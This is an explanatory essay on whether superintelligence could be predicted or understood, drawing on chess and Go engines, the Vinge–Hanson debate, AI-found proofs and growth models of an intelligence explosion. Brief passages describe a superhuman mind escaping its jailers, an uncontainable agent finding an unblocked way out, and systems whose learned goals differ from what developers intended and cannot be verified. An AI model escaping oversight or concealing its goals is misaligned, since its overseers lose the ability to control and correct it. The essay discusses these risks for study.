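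You should also react to a surprising move in opposite ways, depending on which opponent makes it. Deep Blue chooses the move it calculates is most likely to win. If it makes a move you thought very unlikely, it has probably found something good that you overlooked, so you should expect a worse result. You should probably also think less of the move you had expected, since Deep Blue rated it lower. If RandomBlue makes an equally unlikely move, it has probably blundered by chance, and your prospects improve.

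You can expect the chess computer Deep Blue to win without knowing its moves only because you lack logical omniscience, the ability to know everything that follows from what you already know. Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of the googolth digit of pi (a googol is a 1 followed by 100 zeros). Mathematics determines whether the digit is odd, but someone who can't calculate it can reasonably give even odds that it is. Chess is similar, because the rules and the position determine which moves are best. A logically omniscient observer who had Deep Blue's program would know all its moves in advance.

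### How sure the result can be

The Elo rating system, which chess players use to measure strength, turns a difference in ratings into a forecast. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a lead of 800 points, this gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. For a lead of 400 points, it gives about 0.91. Someone who knows both ratings can therefore make a very confident forecast without knowing how the pieces move.

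Actual leads are often smaller. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) estimates the rating of the chess program Stockfish 8 at about 3150. Magnus Carlsen, the world champion, was rated 2872 in January 2020. Stockfish's lead of 278 points gives it an expected score of about 0.83. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, which corresponds to a lead of only about 58 points. Someone who thought the two players were that close could not have been confident of the result beforehand.

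The formula also assumes that both ratings come from the same group of players. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network that earned a rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess but only 2299 when it played mostly against other programs. If both ratings are put into the formula, it predicts that the network would score 97 percent against itself.

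As players approach perfect play, further improvement may bring few extra wins. *Fairer Chess* (2021) reports that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, drew 98 percent of 10,000 games against itself. If perfect play leads to a draw in chess, as it does in tic-tac-toe, even a superintelligence couldn't count on beating a nearly perfect opponent.

### How often anyone predicts a superhuman move

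Ruoss and colleagues' networks learned to estimate how Stockfish 16 would rate each possible move. Stockfish searches many possible continuations before choosing a move, but the networks did not search. One of the smaller networks chose Stockfish's preferred move in 63 percent of test positions. Some of its misses may have been equally good moves, because the researchers counted only one move as correct in each position.

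At 63 percent accuracy, and if errors are independent, the chance of predicting 40 moves in a row is about one in 100 million. Predicting the winner would be far easier. The largest network had a rating of 2299 in the researchers' tournament, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish it had learned from, so Stockfish's expected score against it was about 0.91.

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten chess players built from smaller networks. The players matched Stockfish 16's choice in 21 to 49 percent of positions, and their ratings ranged from 1028 to 1995, compared with 2689 for Stockfish. The best predictor was also the best player, as Vinge's principle would suggest. But the relationship is loose, since of two networks rated 1075 and 1078, one matched 22 percent of Stockfish's moves and the other 29 percent.

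Copying only some of a stronger player's moves can make a player worse. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a mismatch between imitating a program that searches and playing without search. For example, a sacrifice may work only if the next five moves are right, and a player who can't find them would do better with a safer move. Someone who could predict every move wouldn't have this problem, because they would also know the next five.

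Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested four of the world's top grandmasters on positions where AlphaZero used ideas that seemed missing from human games. The grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 0, 25, 33 and 38 percent of the positions. After studying the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, they scored between 42 and 58 percent on new positions based on the same ideas. Each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 positions in total, and the researchers had picked difficult ones, so scores in ordinary games would probably be different. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then rejected it.

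In one of these positions, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero preferred to move it to a different square first, to tempt a pawn into attacking it, and then retreat it to the grandmaster's square. The grandmaster had found the right square but missed that luring the pawn forward would leave a weakness near the enemy king.

Professional Go players also differ from strong programs on most moves. The website Live in the Future reports that Korean league professionals play the first choice of the Go program KataGo 28.5 percent of the time on average, and that Shin Jin-seo has the highest rate among active players, at 37.5 percent. These figures are secondhand, and they reflect the moves players chose when trying to win. Players might match KataGo more often if they were trying to guess its move.

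Many of the human moves that differ from a superhuman Go program's lower the player's chance of winning only slightly. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals with those such a program would have made. By the program's estimate, the median human move lowered the chance of winning by 1.7 percentage points. The players' moves improved after October 2017, when open-source programs began to show their calculations. Seeing only the moves of AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had not helped them much. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 749,190 moves and also found that professionals played better, and more like an AI program, after one became available. People can therefore learn to predict a superior player better,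 even if they never play as well.

Investigators can use the same reasoning to catch cheats. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) describes a game in which one player made a series of moves that most people would never think of, all of them KataGo's first recommendations. The player's estimated chance of winning rose to 99 percent almost without falling, although the opponent was a professional. The paper concludes that the player very likely had help from an AI.

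People play chess worse than Stockfish, but they are also less consistent, and their moves are hard to predict too. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program designed to match the moves of people at a chosen skill level. The best network in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) predicted 55.7 percent of human moves, while Ruoss and colleagues' small network predicted 63 percent of Stockfish's. The comparison is rough because the networks and positions were different, but it casts doubt on Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between predictor and agent.

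### What a forecast of the result requires

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any intersection, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, because the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well and knows the city.

One commenter objected that a pinball's path is also hard to predict, although everyone knows that the ball will end up in the hole. Another replied that predicting the pinball only requires knowing the probability of each bounce, while predicting the result of Kasparov's game also requires knowing that he is trying to win. A different commenter compared the driver to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C even though nobody knows exactly when the heating will come on. This comparison shows that a system needs little intelligence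 for its result to be predictable, as long as it keeps correcting its course toward a known target.

People may not know a superintelligence's target. The rules of chess tell everyone what a player should try to achieve, but today's leading AI systems pick up their goals in training. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment* warns that a system may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended, and that a small error matters more as the system gets better at pursuing the goal. One could try to infer the goal from what the system has done so far. But if a driver has always stopped at the airport, he might have been heading for the fuel station next to it. (Some predictions don't depend on the exact goal, because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means.)

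The agent must also be able to reach its goal in the situation it faces, and a good record doesn't guarantee this. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how an opponent designed to exploit KataGo's weaknesses got it to pass in positions that a human player might have considered won. KataGo then lost under the scoring rules it had trained on. Anyone who knew only how well it played against people would have predicted the opposite result. A forecast can also fail if the agent has an equally capable rival. If two superintelligences have incompatible goals, at least one will fail, and knowing both goals isn't enough to predict which.

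Even a correct forecast of the result may leave out how it will be reached, which may be what people most want to know. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe. This doesn't matter in chess, where only the result counts, but a prediction that a driver will reach the airport on time can be correct even if he hits a pedestrian on the way.

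Side effects are especially hard to foresee if people can't imagine everything the agent might do. Arbital calls such an agent cognitively uncontainable. In the strong form, the agent knows facts that people don't, and people wouldn't recognize its plan as a good one even if they saw it in advance. In the eleventh century, someone who wanted to cool a house would have understood a plan to bring in cold river water, but wouldn't have recognized a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to do it. They would have been even less likely to guess that the fluid inside might damage the ozone layer.

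How much a superintelligence could surprise people probably depends on the subject. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, so a superintelligence might find many unexpected ways to influence people. Chemistry leaves less room for surprise because scientists know its rules very precisely. Even a superintelligence shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold by mixing ordinary chemicals.

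### From unpredictable actions to an unpredictable future

The strong Event Horizon claim also depends on the inference that if a superintelligence's actions are unpredictable, the future is too. One objection, from an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI, is that people who knew the superintelligence's goals could still predict that it would probably achieve them.

Probability theory makes it clearer what the further step involves. The probability of an outcome O is

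P(O) = Σ P(a) × P(O | the agent chooses a),

where the sum runs over every action a that the agent might choose. Vinge's principle limits how well people can estimate P(a), the probability of each action. If O is about equally likely whichever action the agent chooses, this ignorance does no harm. Yudkowsky's friend will get to the airport by any route he is likely to take. If the question is whether the car will pass the cathedral, the answer depends on the route, and a passenger who can't predict the turns can't answer it.

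The formula refers to the agent's choice of action because that choice is evidence about the outcome. If Deep Blue chooses a strange move, that is a good sign for its side, but the same move is a bad sign for RandomBlue's side if RandomBlue chooses it.

Proving the strong unpredictability claim this way would require showing that every useful question about the future resembles the one about the cathedral. Neither Yampolskiy's proof nor the one based on world models includes such an argument. The weak claim has more support, because a superintelligence with great power over the world would make many more questions depend on its particular choices, including questions that people can now answer from experience.

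Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, although people can still make AI safer. The impossibility doesn't follow from his proof, because one can know that a system will do nothing harmful without knowing what it will do. A dog's owner can't predict where in the garden it will run, but can be confident that it won't reach the road if the fence has no gaps. It would be much harder to be sure that a cognitively uncontainable agent wouldn't escape, because it might find a way out that nobody had thought to block.

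## Whether people could understand what superintelligence does

Understanding and prediction are different abilities, and people can have either without the other. Babylonian astronomers forecast lunar eclipses from records of earlier ones, without knowing that the Earth's shadow causes them. Geologists know why earthquakes happen but can't say when the next large one will strike. In the 1998 discussion, which Brin and colleagues republished as a book chapter in 2013, Michael Nielsen warned that understanding "does not necessarily imply predictability".

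Vinge's principle limits how well a weaker mind can foresee a stronger one's moves, so it doesn't settle whether people could understand those moves afterwards. This matters for forecasting because people who understand what a superintelligence has just done can correct their expectations of what it will do next, much as a chess player learns from a lost game. If they could never understand it, they would have to forecast from its past behavior alone.

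### Goldfish and fast dogs

Vinge's main argument that people could not understand posthumans, the minds that would exist after the singularity, was a comparison with animals. In a 2008 interview, which Orban published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge said that a goldfish could not understand the conversation the two men were having. People would be equally unable to understand posthumans. Vinge added that he was more firmly convinced of this than most people who thought about the subject.

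The comparison doesn't fit every kind of superhuman mind. In his 1993 essay, Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a person's that runs much faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. One day for the jailers would be about 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. The jailers could in principle understand any of the prisoner's thoughts, because they are human thoughts, but they would need about 2,700 years to read a transcript of what the prisoner thought during one of their days.

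A July 1998 post on the Extropians email list, *Re: The Singularity*, compares people trying to understand a superintelligence to an old 8086 computer chip trying to crack codes that a much newer chip changes every day. The old chip cracks each code, but only after it has changed. The post still counts this as understanding, which is fair, although understanding that came so late would be of little use to people trying to keep a superintelligence confined.

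Vinge used the example of a sped-up dog to illustrate "strong superhumanity", a mind different in kind from ours. The goldfish comparison is about such minds. If they exist, extra time would not help people understand them.

Vinge also suggested that people might be able to understand superintelligence if the transition took years, because they might become more intelligent as it went on. He recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he met at a conference in 1982, agreed with everything he said except the word "singularity", because Moravec intended "to ride that curve" and expected it to seem smooth and clear to anyone who took part. This would not help people whose intelligence stayed the same.

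### Hanson's threshold

Robin Hanson thought the goldfish comparison assumed a single ladder of intelligence, on which no creature can understand another that is far enough above it. He thought understanding depends on whether a mind can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds in general. Theories of language, logic and computation draw a sharp line between general systems, which can express and work out an enormous range of things, and much more restricted ones. Animals have impressive skills but very little ability to abstract from their experiences or tell others about them, while people crossed that line when they acquired general language.

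On this account, goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish can't think abstractly. They would be no better at understanding a very stupid creature that could talk. People and posthumans can both think abstractly, so the goldfish's failure is poor evidence that people would fail to understand posthumans. Vinge's example of a dog has the same weakness.

In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) accepted that one person can deal with only so much complexity, but he saw no such limit for humanity as a whole. Nobody understands every part of an airliner, yet groups of people design, build and repair airliners. He concluded that enough people with enough time could understand almost anything important. If posthumans were incomprehensible, he argued, the sciences of mind must have missed all the most important concepts, and human minds must be unable to grasp them. He thought this unlikely,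 and pointed out how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

Hanson was replying to Damien Sullivan, who had a related objection. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that another one can, if it has enough time and memory. A person with unlimited paper and patience could therefore reproduce anything done by a superintelligence that ran on a computer. But the person could do this without understanding the calculation. A clerk who worked through a tax program by hand, one instruction at a time, could get every result right without learning that the program had to do with tax.

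The argument from groups has a similar gap. Engineers can share the work of understanding an airliner because people designed it in parts with fairly simple connections. A superintelligence would have less need to design things this way. If every part of a machine affected every other, a thousand engineers who each understood one part might still not understand how the whole worked.

There could be another threshold above people. Before language, no animal could have described what it lacked, and people may be just as unable to describe what they lack now. Hanson accepted that the best understanding of some new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop them, or at least learn them from someone else. His argument greatly weakens the goldfish comparison, but it doesn't prove that human understanding has no limit.

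### What insects know about people

Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the email discussion in 1998, thought that even insects do better than such comparisons suggest. Insects probably don't understand anything in the human sense, but Finney argued that the model of the world built into their instincts often works when they have to deal with people. A butterfly avoids large animals, which serves it well because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without any idea of what people are. Finney thought we might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans even if their thoughts were far beyond us.

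The butterfly can predict danger without understanding it because its ancestors lived among large animals for millions of years, and those that failed to avoid them left fewer descendants. People will have no such history with superintelligences when they first need to predict what they will do. The butterfly's rule of avoiding large animals also doesn't protect it from a farmer who plows up the meadow where it feeds, because nothing in its model of the world corresponds to farming.

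### Vinge's answer

Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, and he described a superhuman mind that people might partly understand. Much of what the human brain does is unconscious, and the same might be true of a greater mind. The part that made decisions might be no deeper than a person, but it would have extraordinarily good "intuition", because a vast amount of unconscious work would lie behind each decision. People might be able to follow its decisions without knowing where the intuitions came from.

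In a short 1996 essay attached to his reply, Vinge called the posthuman world in a sense "beyond human knowing" and then described it by comparing it to bacteria and business corporations. Bacteria of very different types pass genes to one another, so a useful adaptation can survive even when the bacteria that first had it are outcompeted. Companies merge and split, and a failed company's knowledge often survives elsewhere. Posthuman minds might likewise join to work on a hard problem and later divide into smaller minds, with no fixed boundary between one self and the next. A reader can understand this description without being able to imagine living that way.

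By then Hanson and Vinge disagreed less than their language suggested. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) accepted the milder form of Vinge's claim and thought the central issue was now timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that it is very hard to envision the world of our descendants after another billion years of technical progress. Vinge expected that much change within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

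### Learning from AlphaZero

Chess is one way to test whether people can learn ideas from a superhuman program. AlphaZero taught itself to play, so it might have found ideas that people never had. Schut and colleagues searched for such ideas in the numbers that its neural network computes internally from a position. They used optimization to find patterns in these numbers that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They treated these patterns as possible concepts and kept only those that another network could learn from examples and that contained something missing from human games.

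They then tested the four grandmasters on positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's calculations, all four scored between 6 and 42 percentage points higher on new positions.

The players' scores are consistent with tests of 12 positions for three of them and 16 for the fourth, both before and after studying. If so, the four together found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards, and the smallest improvement was one position. All four studied the calculations, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved just by practicing on strange positions. The new positions may also have been easier. Still, every player improved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AlphaZero's concepts were beyond them.

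The method favored this result, however, because the researchers discarded any concept that another network couldn't learn from examples. The grandmasters therefore never saw the concepts they were least likely to understand. Even after studying the rest, they missed AlphaZero's move about half the time.

Other research suggests that strong chess networks do have ideas that are hard to translate. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested whether the internal activity of a grandmaster-level network represented human concepts such as control of the center. They could detect these concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, where the network begins to process a position, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in the deeper layers, closer to the choice of move. The researchers describe the network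 as drifting toward "alien representations", but it might just be discarding information it has already used.

### Proofs that people could read

Two cases arose in mathematics in late 2026. One concerned 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that every condition in the formula is satisfied. Each condition lists up to three variable settings, any one of which satisfies it. With 100 variables, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible combinations. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for methods that avoid trying every combination.

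On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic (2026) posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. In the title, 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. For example, if the exponent were the square root of n, going from 100 variables to 10,000 would raise it only from 10 to 100.

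Researchers had assumed the hypothesis in many results about the difficulty of other problems, so most of them presumably didn't expect it to be disproved. Yet Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reported that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. To simplify a proof, someone usually has to understand which parts of it are necessary. This therefore looks like a result that people failed to predict but understood very quickly, though the evidence would be weaker if the researchers used AI to find the simplifications.

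The other case was the invariant subspace problem. If you rotate ordinary space around an axis, every point on the axis stays on it. The axis is an invariant subspace, a smaller space that the operation maps into itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the question with a counterexample, an operator that has no such subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

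A proof checker tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. It would accept a correct proof of ten million lines, too long for anyone to understand, so passing the check shows that a theorem is true but not that anyone understands why. The five-page paper and the simpler proofs are better evidence of human understanding, though a mathematician might follow the whole paper and still have no idea how anyone would have thought of the operator.

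The implications of these cases for superintelligence are less clear. The systems that found the proofs had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics, and their results addressed questions that people had posed in human terms. AlphaZero had no such training, so chess is the better test of whether people can learn unfamiliar concepts, although it is a far smaller subject than mathematics. None of these systems is a clear example of strong superhumanity, but they do show that a machine can make discoveries that people had not made and can still understand.

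### Strategies and values

Vinge once suggested that after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if people could state it and measure success objectively. He accepted a correction from Nielsen, who gave examples of clear goals that even a superintelligence couldn't reach. The condition about measuring success is still useful here. A proof meets it, and so does a chess strategy, since anyone can play more games and count the wins.

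Advice about the world is often hard to check. Suppose a superintelligence tells a city to close a bridge because of the effects on traffic, shops and local politics over the next ten years. The city can close the bridge and see what happens, but it can't rerun those ten years with the bridge open. The reasons for the advice may consist of thousands of small facts, none of which matters much by itself. A summary short enough for officials to understand would leave out most of them, and the officials would have to trust whoever chose what to include.

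A superintelligence's values might be easier to understand than its strategies. Bostrom imagined one whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. That goal is far removed from human concerns, but a child could understand it. Discovering that the system had this goal would be harder, because developers don't write out the goals of today's leading systems line by line, and no proof checker can confirm what a system reports about its own aims.

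Even people who knew a superintelligence's goal might not understand the world it produced. Bostrom's example was a universe arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible. We might not know what physical structure would achieve this, and if someone showed us the structure, we still wouldn't know what it felt like to be part of it.

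## Growth models that reach infinity on a definite date

I. J. Good did not work out how fast each generation of machines would follow the last. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modeled the process mathematically in 1985, and economists and computer scientists have since built many similar models. In some of them, the quality of AI reaches infinity on a definite date. Such a date looks like a precise version of Vinge's limit on prediction, since the model gives no forecasts beyond it.

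### Solving the equation

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, for instance how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing. A simple model of self-improvement is

dA/dt = c·A^(1+ε),

where dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, c sets the overall pace, and ε (epsilon) determines the kind of growth. Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, c·A^ε. If ε is zero, this rate is constant and A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If ε is above zero, the interest rate goes up as the savings do, and the growth is hyperbolic.

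To solve the equation for positive ε, divide both sides by A^(1+ε) and integrate from the starting value A0:

A0^(−ε) − A(t)^(−ε) = ε·c·t.

As A grows without limit, A(t)^(−ε) shrinks to zero, so the left side can never exceed A0^(−ε). The right side keeps growing and reaches that value at

T* = 1/(ε·c·A0^ε).

Before the blow-up date T*, A(t) = A0·(1 − t/T*)^(−1/ε). This hyperbolic growth passes every finite level before T*. Exponential growth also passes every finite level eventually, but it is still finite on every date.

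Growth can reach infinity on a definite date because each doubling takes only 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, or about 0.76 times as long when ε is 0.39. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4, the third 2.6, and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 19 months.

### Where ε comes from

In a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, ideas improve technology at the rate dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ, leaving out a constant. E is research effort, λ measures how strongly extra effort raises output, and β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. As long as people do the research, E depends mainly on how many researchers there are. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient supports twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives an exponent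 of 1 + λ − β, so

ε = λ − β = β(r − 1), where r = λ/β.

The returns ratio r therefore determines whether software quality reaches infinity in finite time, which happens if r is above 1. At exactly 1, quality grows exponentially, and below 1 it grows more slowly than that. If research effort and software have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. When r is above 1, doubling the effort eventually more than doubles software quality, and the better software then supports a workforce more than twice as large.

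*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes its values from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Chan and colleagues' central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give r = 1.386 and ε = 0.39. Li and colleagues present the resulting dates as illustrations of their theorems, not as forecasts.

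Even if r is known, the blow-up date still depends on λ. If r stays at 1.386 but λ is 1 instead of 1.40, β falls to 0.72 and ε to 0.28, and the blow-up comes after 23.3 months instead of 16.7.

The starting pace is also easy to misread. Chan and colleagues assume an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and Li and colleagues show that this phrase can mean several things:

- A might rise at first by an amount that would add 100 percent in 4.5 months if it went up in a straight line. The blow-up then comes at 4.5/0.39 = 11.5 months.
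- The initial percentage growth rate might be one that would double A in 4.5 months if it stayed constant. This rate is ln 2/4.5, or about 15.4 percent a month with continuous compounding, and 1/(0.39 × 0.154) gives 16.7 months.
- A might really double in the first 4.5 months, speeding up as it goes. The blow-up then comes at 4.5/(1 − 2^(−0.39)) = 19.0 months.

The latest date is 65 percent further off than the earliest, although nobody has changed an estimate.

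### Small errors near the blow-up date

A 5 percent error in c changes T* by about 5 percent, as does a 5 percent error in ε if A starts at 1. The effect on A can be much larger. On the constant-rate reading, which puts the blow-up at 16.65 months, the central estimate of software quality at month 16 is about 4,100 times its starting level. If the true value of c is 5 percent lower, the figure is about 525 times. If it is 5 percent higher, the blow-up comes four days before month 16, and the model gives no value for that date.

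With exponential growth at the same initial rate, A would be 11.8 times its starting value in month 16. A rate 5 percent lower would give 10.4, a difference small enough to plan around. Chaotic systems such as the weather also magnify small errors, but their quantities stay finite. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or hyperbolic, a median forecast may give decision-makers little information because the margins of error widen so fast.

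Forecasts of the date are much more accurate than forecasts of A. In the same example, A reaches 1,000 in month 15.5, a million about a month later, and infinity 2.3 days after that. A forecaster could therefore be nearly right about when the software passes a million times its starting quality but have no idea how good it will be at the end of that week.

No physical quantity could follow the curve to infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes one would, and Chan and colleagues treat the blow-up as the point where their model breaks down. The equation can therefore hold until T* at the latest, though a better model might describe what happens after that date, as a better theory might for the singularities of general relativity.

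### The population formula of 1960

The best-known test of such a model ended in November 2026. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The formula reaches infinity when t is 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. In terms of the earlier equation, ε is about 1, so the percentage growth rate of the population is nearly proportional to the population itself.

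| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For thirty years after publication, the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. In 1990 the prediction was about 5 percent too low, and someone checking it then might have concluded that doomsday would, if anything, come early. By 2020 the prediction was 3.4 times the actual population.

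The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the late 1960s at about 2 percent a year and has since fallen below 1 percent. For most of history, more people meant more inventions, which produced more food, which allowed more children to survive. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that population growth had been roughly proportional to population for much of the past million years. This hyperbolic growth ended because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer and better educated and as contraception spread, not because food or space ran short.

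People's choice to have smaller families has no direct equivalent for AI systems, because a company with enough computers can run as many copies as it likes. But the company might use the copies for something other than AI research, which would weaken the loop in a similar way. Li and colleagues calculate how much diversion would prevent the blow-up. Diverting a constant share, however large, only delays it. With their values, growth becomes merely exponential if the diverted share rises to 47 percent by the time software is ten times as good as at the start, and to 85 percent by the time it is a thousand times as good.

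### A distribution instead of a date

The equation treats progress as smooth, but real improvements come one at a time and at irregular intervals. Li and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with a random process. Each improvement multiplies A by the same factor, and the wait for the next one is random but gets shorter on average as A rises. The process is still certain to reach infinity in finite time if r is above 1, and never does otherwise, but the model now gives a probability distribution for the date instead of a single date.

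The width of the distribution depends on the size of the improvements. The table uses the constant-rate reading of the 4.5-month doubling time, so that every row starts with the same average growth. All times are in months.

| Each improvement | Expected blow-up | Middle 90 percent of dates | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Expected time of detection | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
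| 1 percent | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10 percent | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The date is fairly definite if progress consists of many small steps, because luck averages out. With only a few large steps, one slow or fast discovery can shift the date by a year or more. The chance that growth reaches infinity within twelve months is under 1 percent if each step is a 10 percent improvement, and 14 percent if each step is a doubling.

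As the date approaches, the forecast's uncertainty shrinks in absolute terms but not relative to the time remaining. When each improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37 percent of its expected value, which is 3.7 months when ten months remain on average and 11 days when one month remains. The ratio stays constant because the process starts again after each improvement as a faster copy of itself.

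Suppose a government needs twelve months to put a safeguard in place and wants a 95 percent chance of finishing before the blow-up. It must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the model, the expected doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late.

These results assume known values for r and the other parameters, but Li and colleagues also considered uncertain values. One estimate that Chan and colleagues cite puts r between 0.727 and 2.094 with 90 percent probability. Using a lognormal distribution that fits this range, Li and colleagues get a 74 percent chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait in the smooth model is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite, even though a blow-up is certain whenever r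 exceeds 1, because values of r just above 1 imply enormously long waits.

### How soon anyone could tell

Li and colleagues then asked how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. They made the task as easy as possible. The observer knows the initial rate of improvement and exactly how fast it would increase in an explosion, records every improvement as it arrives, and makes one decision at the end. For small improvements, the number needed is approximately

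n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3).

Here z depends on the acceptable chance of error and is 1.645 for 5 percent, and ℓ is the amount each improvement adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate. For improvements of size h, ℓ equals ε·ln(1 + h).

For 10 percent improvements, ℓ = 0.39 × ln 1.1 = 0.0372. The first factor is 3.19 and the second is 8.98, so n is 28.6, which rounds up to 29 improvements. The formula is approximate, and the exact minimum is 30. Those 30 improvements take 11.4 months on average, two-thirds of the expected 17.0. By then the software is 1.1^30, or about 17, times as good as at the start.

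A real observer would do worse. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that someone who didn't know the initial rate would need about 1.59 times as many improvements, or about 46, which would leave roughly three months. Real observers also see product releases and research papers instead of a clean list of improvements, and they can't be sure which ones matter. But they may have evidence that the model ignores, such as direct reports of how much research AI systems are doing.

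### Any fixed delay prevents the blow-up

In the models so far, a better AI researcher starts work as soon as someone invents it. In practice, developers have to train, test and install a new system first. Li and colleagues added a fixed delay D between an improvement and its effect on the research workforce, and found that the blow-up disappears for any delay above zero and any value of r.

If the delay is three months, the workforce over the next three months consists entirely of systems that exist now. That workforce is finite, so it makes finite progress in that time. The same reasoning applies to every later three-month period, so progress remains finite at every date. The proof requires every improvement to pass through the delay. If some took effect at once, the result might not hold.

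Finite growth can still be extremely fast. With r above 1, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every D × ln 2/ln r, which is 6.4 months for a three-month delay and r = 1.386. At that pace, software that was a thousand times as good as at the start would be a million times as good after 6.4 months and a trillion times as good after another 6.4. A delay replaces the infinite value with a very large one, and most people affected by the growth might not notice the difference.

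Ord reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. For any equation dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value A0 to infinity. If the integral is finite, A reaches infinity on a definite date. For f(A) = A·ln A, the integral is infinite, so A never reaches infinity, even though it grows faster than any exponential. Ord argues that researchers have overlooked this kind of growth because they usually assume that f(A) is a power of A, which produces either growth no faster than exponential or infinity in finite time.

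Ord pays particular attention to the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to its successor. Growth can reach infinity on a definite date only if this time approaches zero. If generations took six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on, infinitely many would fit into a year. But if testing each new system took at least a week, a year could hold at most 52 generations. Ord expects that any period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the generation time.

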